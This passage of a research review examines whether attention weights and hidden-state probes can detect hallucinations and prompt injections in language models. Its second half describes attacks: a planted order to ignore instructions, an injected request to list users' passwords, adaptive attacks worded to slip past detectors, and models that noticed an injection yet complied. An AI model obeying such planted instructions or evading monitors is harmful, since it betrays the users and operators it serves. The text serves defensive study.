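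Binkowski and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six question-answering data sets. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answers, and the researchers counted incorrect answers as hallucinations and discarded refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 on SQuADv2 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory. Attention can therefore help predict memory errors too, although the reason is less clear than for contextual errors.

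It is also unclear how much the graph adds. A similar classifier that used only the largest attention weights from tokens to themselves reached 0.84 on TriviaQA. To justify using the Laplacian, the researchers report that 91% of heads differed significantly between right and wrong answers, compared with 80% for an older attention score. But they counted the ten eigenvalues from each answer as separate examples, which makes small differences more likely to look significant. The main results compare LapEigvals only with other attention methods, so they don't show whether it works better than methods that use hidden states or the model's own confidence.

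### Comparing signals on the same text

Wang, Liu and colleagues made that comparison for several simpler features in *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025). They tested for contextual errors on news summaries and for factual errors on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. Each figure is the average of the detector's accuracy on hallucinated text and its accuracy on factual text, so guessing gives 50%.

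| Feature | News summaries | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 80.5% | 74.5% |
| Hidden state in the last layer | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Attention entropy | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Lowest token probability | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Probability of the whole sequence | 58.5% | 54.5% |

As expected, the lookback ratio has its advantage on summaries, where the model has a document to look back at. However, the formula that Wang and colleagues print measures attention to all earlier tokens, including the model's own output. If they used it as printed, the ratio is 1 minus a token's attention weight on itself, and doesn't measure attention to the document specifically.

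Entropy is a weak signal in this comparison. Hallucinated text had higher entropy on average, but the values for the two kinds of text overlapped too much to tell them apart. Entropy also rose in correct responses when the researchers added the answer to the prompt, presumably because there was more text to attend to. High entropy can therefore occur even when the model has good evidence.

Output uncertainty is sometimes a better sign than attention that a model is making things up. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compared the two in models that process speech. Attention features did better on recordings like those in the training data, while uncertainty did better on noisy telephone conversations.

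### New datasets and new models

A detector is most useful if it works on texts and models for which nobody has labelled errors, but detectors often lose most of the signal on a new data set. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a lookback detector trained on summaries fell from 83% accuracy to 54% on HaluEval, and one trained on HaluEval fell from 75% to 57% on summaries. Detectors based on hidden states fell to 53% and 52%. The two kinds of hallucination evidently don't share a pattern that these detectors can learn.

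LapEigvals transfers better between similar data sets. Trained on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.82 on another set of factual questions, NQ-Open, but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its developers point out that TruthfulQA is small and unbalanced, which may account for part of the drop.

Moving a detector to another model is difficult because heads are numbered arbitrarily. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions had a correlation of only 0.04. To transfer their detector, Chuang and colleagues had fitted a linear map from the heads of a 13-billion-parameter model to those of the 7-billion one. On marked passages in answers to questions, the transferred detector scored 0.81, compared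 with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model.

LEMON needs no such map, because its result doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. One version applies the same small network to every head and then combines the results. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on five models, tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each of the six. The AUROCs are averages over the three tasks in RAGTruth.

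| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratio, with heads matched between models | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON without attention | 0.645 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

LEMON combines attention with token probabilities, so attention accounts for only part of its lead over raw probabilities. LEMON beats the version without attention by about 0.05, which is a fairer measure of what attention adds. Attention alone and probabilities alone do about equally well.

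The same detectors also worked on questions that ten other models answered from memory, with an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Each test had only 53 to 100 examples, but the average suggests that some of the signal carries over from contextual errors to memory errors. None of these figures is high enough for an operator to block answers automatically.

### Labels, length and question type

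In most of these studies, another language model labeled which statements were hallucinated. Chuang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 70 summaries and found 97% agreement. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label the outputs of the models that RAGTruth doesn't cover. If a judge is stricter with long or unusual answers, a detector trained on its labels will learn the same bias.

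*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone often predicts hallucinations as well as or better than more sophisticated detectors, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer. Attention features can easily reflect length. For example, if every row spreads its weight evenly, the tenth-largest Laplacian eigenvalue is −0.17 in a text of 12 tokens and −0.0005 in a text of 100 tokens, although the head behaves the same way in both. The prompt adds the same number of tokens to every text, which reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. Neither Chuang and colleagues nor Binkowski and colleagues include answer length among their baselines.

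One remedy is to test a detector separately on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that doesn't use attention. Its AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when the answers were split by length into four equal groups, so length can't explain most of its success. It fell to 0.87 for the longest tenth of the answers.

LapEigvals could also be predicting errors from the question alone, because it uses the attention patterns of both the question and the answer. For example, it could learn that the model usually fails on questions about obscure people. To rule this out, researchers could sample several answers to each question and test whether the detector separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

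A more basic flaw in some benchmarks is that researchers run a model over ready-made answers instead of letting it write its own. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that this inflated the AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used collections, and that most established detectors fell close to chance after a correction. Two probes on hidden states still reached 0.91 on one benchmark, but on RAGTruth every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. That is well below LEMON's scores on the same collection, though the two studies used different detectors and models. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn against comparing scores across benchmarks at all, because benchmarks differ in what they count as a hallucination, how they obtain the answers, and whether they score single tokens or whole responses.

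Confident errors are a harder problem than flawed benchmarks. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data with misleading regularities, such as a surname that usually, but not always, goes with a certain nationality. As these regularities became stronger, detectors based on attention, perplexity and hidden states all became much less precise. A model that follows a strong but misleading pattern may process a wrong answer much as it would a right one.

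### From flagging errors to preventing them

A detector can be useful without measuring the cause of an error. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used LEMON to stop an answer as soon as an error became likely, so users saw only the text before that point. Across different thresholds, this method let through less hallucinated text than stopping based on token probabilities, and it added only 6% to 8% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

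Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight versions of the next eight tokens, then used their detector to keep the one with the best score. In a test on 1,000 news articles, this reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414. The method only discards low-scoring continuations and never changes an attention weight, so it would work just as well if low lookback ratios accompanied hallucinations without causing them. A detector that read only the text, trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, achieved practically the same reduction.

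Researchers have to change attention to find out whether it causes errors. In the retrieval-head experiments, models that were prevented from attending to the relevant passage invented answers. Losing access to a document can therefore cause hallucinations, but an intact model's hallucinations may have other causes, as the summary of the parks article probably did.

*Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* tries to reduce contextual hallucinations by changing attention weights. A classifier identifies attention patterns likely to lead to a hallucination, and the method then uses gradients to shift their weights towards the relevant context. A drop in errors may not be due to the edit, since a second attempt at an answer can succeed by chance. A convincing test would compare the edited answers with unedited second attempts and with answers produced after equally large edits to other heads.

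*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations from a model's hidden states, but pushing those states in the direction the probes had identified did not correct the hallucinations. The same could be true of attention. Even a high AUROC for a detector that reads attention weights is therefore a reason to check the answers it flags, but not to assume that changing those weights would correct them.

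## Can attention patterns show that a model is obeying injected instructions?

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens, so anyone who controls part of the data can plant an instruction there. For example, if a shop uses a model to summarise customer reviews, a reviewer could tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the product very bad. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, a web page or tool output. The risk is greatest for agents, because they can send messages and run code.

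A model can follow an injected instruction only if information about it reaches the position where the model writes its answer. In a standard transformer, attention carries that information between positions, so obedience might leave a trace in the attention weights. However, a model also has to attend to harmless data to summarise it, so a detector has to distinguish reading a text from obeying it.

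### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examines attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. On ordinary inputs, some heads attend strongly from this token to the user's instruction. When the data contains a planted instruction, these heads shift attention from the user's instruction to the planted one, which the paper calls the distraction effect. The types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the user's instruction.

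Their detector, Attention Tracker, measures this shift with a focus score. If $A_h(I)$ is the total weight that head $h$ puts on the instruction and $A_h(D)$ the total weight it puts on the data, the head's focus is

$$F_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}.$$

The focus score of a text is the average of $F_h$ over a few selected heads, and a low score triggers an alarm. The original paper defines the score as $A_h(I)$ alone, but Kawasaki and Lee point out that the published code divides by the sum. With two selected heads and invented weights:

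| | Weight on instruction | Weight on data | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, clean text | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Head 2, clean text | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Head 1, planted instruction | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Head 2, planted instruction | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The focus score falls from 0.675 to 0.25. The rest of each row's weight goes to tokens that belong to neither part, such as an attention sink. Dividing by the sum leaves these tokens out, so a head can have a high focus score even if it puts almost all its weight on a sink.

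To select the heads, Hung and colleagues told each model to say a random word and added one of 30 harmless sentences written by GPT-4. In the attack version, they appended an order to ignore the instruction and say something else. They kept a head if

$$m_{\text{clean}} - 4\,s_{\text{clean}} > m_{\text{attack}} + 4\,s_{\text{attack}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of its score. A head that averages 0.75 on clean texts and 0.25 under attack passes if both standard deviations are 0.03 (0.63 against 0.37), but not if both are 0.07 (0.47 against 0.53).

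In Llama 3 8B, only about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed. On deepset, a public collection of short prompts, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for the average of all heads. A stricter rule left about one head and lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

Across five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on deepset and a second benchmark. Two classifiers that read only the text each did well on one benchmark and much worse on the other. The deepset texts have no user instruction, so Hung and colleagues added "Say xxxxxx" to each one. This instruction closely resembles the one they had used to select the heads. When they tried other instructions with a small Qwen2 model, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, so the resemblance helped at most a little.

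### Noticing an instruction and being steered by it

A planted instruction doesn't always compromise the model. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, therefore tested detectors separately on attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs for each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt had the same layout, with one field for the user's task and another for outside text such as a support ticket or a login record.

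An attack counted as successful only if the model followed the planted instruction, not if it just quoted the instruction or warned about it. Another language model judged each response twice, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. In total, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors that read a model's internal values:

- *Attention Tracker* used 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Qwen3.6 is a hybrid model, so only ten of its layers have attention weights to read.
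- *The presence probe*, adapted from *PIShield* (2025), is a classifier trained on the last token's hidden state to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- *The exposure probe* is a similar classifier, trained to recognise that an agent has just read an injection in a tool's output.
- *The role probe* measures how much the model's internal representation of the outside text resembles that of an operator's instructions.
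- *The concept readout* checks whether hidden states point towards words such as "injection" or "fraud". It also uses the first tokens of the response, so it can't block an answer before the model starts writing.

The table shows AUROCs, each measured against the same benign inputs.

| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
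|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks on both models, but it often missed attacks that failed. The presence probe had the opposite pattern. Across all attacks, Attention Tracker ranked third on Qwen (0.794) and fourth on Gemma (0.707).

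Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by distinguishing recognition from influence. The model can easily recognise a blatant attack, which produces a strong signal for a presence probe and may also help the model refuse. In one failed attack, the planted text told Gemma to pose as an auditing program and list users' passwords. Gemma's summary instead described the text as an attempt to trick an AI. A subtler instruction may be harder to recognise but influence the model more. Attention Tracker responds to influence because it measures which parts of the input the model attends to just before it answers.

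A model can also detect a problem and comply anyway. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to discuss only recipes. A user claimed that this restriction had ended and asked for a reason to recycle. The assistant said recycling was outside its original scope, then answered the question.

Other work that Gupta and Tembey cite suggests that this is common. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which an agent based on Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had detected it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In the work on BASIS, another detector, a probe trained to recognise injections reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953. An operator who wants to know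 whether an attack is working therefore needs a detector that measures attack success or has learned to predict it.

Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks may have other causes. Successful and failed attacks can differ in wording, length and type, as Gupta and Tembey acknowledge. They also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all made by the same method. These strengthened attacks make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so the detector could partly be responding to features of that method. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, yet the gap between successful and failed attacks is about as large, so the method can't be the main explanation there.

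The results also don't show that the shift in attention causes the model to obey. To test that, researchers would have to block the selected heads' attention to the planted text and see whether the attack still worked. Gupta and Tembey leave such interventions to future work.

Even a reliable measure of an instruction's influence would not show whether the instruction is malicious. If a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a document, the agent should attend to those steps. Gupta and Tembey cite a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which defences often blocked helpful instructions of this kind.

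### Why the signal fades in tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on the same five models as Hung and colleagues, after correcting a bug in the original code that misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data. They confirmed the high scores on the short prompts in deepset, with an average AUROC of 0.97. But on AgentDojo, in which an agent reads long, structured tool outputs such as bank records, the average was only 0.57, close to chance. Scores for individual models on AgentDojo ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2-1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B.

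Kawasaki and Lee then developed an alternative called AttnDA, which uses the focus of every head and gives each one a weight. Leaving aside a term that prevents extreme values, the weight of head $h$ is

$$w_h = \frac{m_h^{\text{attack}} - m_h^{\text{clean}}}{v_h^{\text{attack}} + v_h^{\text{clean}}},$$

where $m_h$ is the mean and $v_h$ the variance of the head's focus in the training texts. The score of a new text is $\sum_h w_h F_h$, and a higher score indicates an attack.

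Suppose one head's focus on the instruction typically falls from 0.70 to 0.40 under attack, and its two variances add up to 0.02. Its weight is $-0.30/0.02 = -15$. Another head's focus rises from 0.30 to 0.40, with variances that add up to 0.01, so its weight is $+10$. A typical clean text then scores $-15 \times 0.70 + 10 \times 0.30 = -7.5$, and a typical attack scores $-15 \times 0.40 + 10 \times 0.40 = -2$. Both heads help separate the two texts, but Attention Tracker would discard the second because it keeps only heads whose focus falls.

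The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five models. "Synthetic" means the researchers fitted the detector to Hung and colleagues' artificial sentences, and "same source" means they fitted it to other examples from the same test collection.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
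| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (long tool outputs) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Choosing Attention Tracker's heads on AgentDojo itself raised its score there to only 0.62, while AttnDA scored 0.94. But when Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on one of the other three collections, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The attention weights evidently contain the information needed for detection, but a detector has to learn from similar material to use it.

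The weights that AttnDA learned for Qwen2-1.5B suggest a reason. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of the heads shifted attention towards the user's instruction under attack. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, almost every head shifted attention away from it, as Attention Tracker assumes. The weights learned on AgentDojo also had little in common with those learned on the other datasets, with a cosine similarity between 0.06 and 0.17 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated).

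Kawasaki and Lee don't explain why so many heads move the other way. Some heads may attend to the user's request when the data contains something that conflicts with it, which would suggest that the model has detected the conflict rather than obeyed the injected instruction.

This evidence rests on very few examples. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples for both training and testing. The 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few texts. About a quarter of the heads changed direction in more than 25% of repeated fits, so the figure of 41.7% is only a rough estimate.

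The other agent collections also have weaknesses. InjecAgent provided 992 attacks but only 16 clean texts. For LLMail-Inject, a language model produced the clean emails by deleting the attacks from real entries, so the clean and attack emails also differ in length, which a detector could use to tell them apart.

A classifier that Kawasaki and Lee trained on hidden states from the last layer also transferred poorly. It reached 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained there, but only 0.54 to 0.59 when trained on another collection. Over all 12 combinations of different training and test collections, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. One likely reason is that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which a classifier can mistake for signs of an attack.

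Detectors in general rank differently on different tests. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares fifteen of them on tool outputs from two agent benchmarks and on BIPIA, an older test of indirect injection. The rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo, one of the agent benchmarks, were unrelated (Kendall's τ of 0.01), and even the rankings on the two agent benchmarks agreed only weakly (0.28).

### Reconciling the two studies

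Attention Tracker looks strong in Gupta and Tembey's study but nearly useless in part of Kawasaki and Lee's. The choice of attacks explains some of the difference. Gupta and Tembey's AUROC of 0.949 covers only successful attacks, whereas Kawasaki and Lee counted every planted instruction as an attack, whether or not the model followed it. If only 10% of the attacks on Qwen3.6 had succeeded, Attention Tracker's overall AUROC would have been about $0.1 \times 0.949 + 0.9 \times 0.691$, or 0.72, where 0.691 is its AUROC on failed attacks. Even with no successful attacks, it would have been 0.69, so the mix of successful and failed attacks alone can't explain Kawasaki and Lee's 0.57.

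The form of the prompts probably accounts for much of the rest. Gupta and Tembey placed the task directly before the outside text, with both clearly labelled, and the examples they print are short. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two may be less explicit in a real agent's work. In AgentDojo, the planted instruction sits inside a long, structured tool output. Llama 3's focus scores for clean and attacked texts largely overlapped there, but on deepset the clean texts had clearly higher scores.

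Length could explain the difference in results, but the evidence on it conflicts. Hung and colleagues kept the instruction fixed, lengthened the data and found that Llama 3's focus score hardly fell. AgentDojo's texts differ from deepset's in structure and content as well as length, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Gupta and Tembey's models are also newer and much larger than Kawasaki and Lee's. The most useful next experiment would be to run the newer models on AgentDojo and record which attacks succeed.

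Both studies have links to companies that sell AI security. HiddenLayer sponsored Kawasaki and Lee's work, and Kawasaki gives a HiddenLayer email address. Kawasaki and Lee proposed AttnDA themselves, while Gupta and Tembey compared five methods from other groups. Independent tests would be valuable, though neither link is a reason to dismiss the results.

### Setting the alarm

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested Attention Tracker on a benchmark built from multiple-choice questions. The detector had an AUROC of 1.00 and raised no false alarms, but it missed 69% of the attacks.

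A detector that scores every attack lower than every clean text can still miss attacks if the operator sets the threshold at the wrong level. Suppose clean texts have focus scores between 0.80 and 0.95, and attacks between 0.40 and 0.70. An alarm that goes off only below 0.50 would miss most attacks. A threshold of 0.75 would catch all of them, but to find it, the operator needs examples that resemble the texts the system will meet. Gupta and Tembey report only AUROCs, so their results don't show how many successful attacks a working alarm would stop.

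In long documents, the alarm was too sensitive instead. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, planted instructions in artificial documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and tested nine detectors with Llama 3.1 8B. Each task had 100 documents. Attention Tracker's error rates were:

| Task | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing scientific papers | 43% | 3% |
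| Screening job applicants | 35% | 0% |
| Summarising emails | 43% | 21% |
| Reviewing program code | 23% | 19% |

A conference that used this detector would wrongly accuse more than four in ten honest authors. But the detector flagged far more attacked documents than clean ones, so length alone doesn't erase the signal. PIShield raised no false alarms on the same documents but missed between 13% and 85% of the attacks. Most of these attacks worked on the undefended model, so the difference between the two detectors fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that presence probes do worse on successful attacks. Different thresholds could also produce this difference.

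Several of the other detectors flagged nearly every document or none. Liu and colleagues suggest that long texts may dilute a detector's signal or that the position of the planted text may matter, but they do not identify the cause.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who know which detector they face can word their attacks to evade it. When Jia and colleagues simulated such attackers, Attention Tracker missed most of the attacks. The test covered only 75 cases and one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it assumed that the attacker had full access to the model. But every attack that escaped detection still made the model do what the attacker wanted. A model can therefore obey a planted instruction while the selected heads appear to focus on the user's instruction, so a high focus score is not evidence that the model is safe.

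Some papers introducing detectors report better results. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method that uses attention weights to trace a response back to the passages that led to it. It reports that the method was robust to adapted attacks, and attributes this to the difficulty of writing a text that steers the model without drawing its attention. The results of Jia and colleagues are evidence against such a difficulty as a general rule, though AttnTrace has a different task and combines the weights differently. *PIShield* also reports that its probe missed few adapted attacks.

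Developers' own tests can be too lenient, because it is hard to attack one's own method as persistently as an outsider would. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several kinds of defence on a 4-billion-parameter model. On average, the most effective fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most effective adapted attack 41.8%. Some defences that had done very well against fixed attacks were among those whose performance dropped most against adapted ones.

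Companies that run closed models can test attention-based detectors themselves because they have access to the attention weights. Google did this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), using multi-turn conversations and automatically generated attacks. It measured false alarms as well as the share of attacks caught, as Jia and colleagues recommend.

Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks to make the models obey them more often, but did not adapt any attack to evade a detector. Their 0.949 therefore measures how well Attention Tracker recognises successful attacks by people who aren't trying to evade it.
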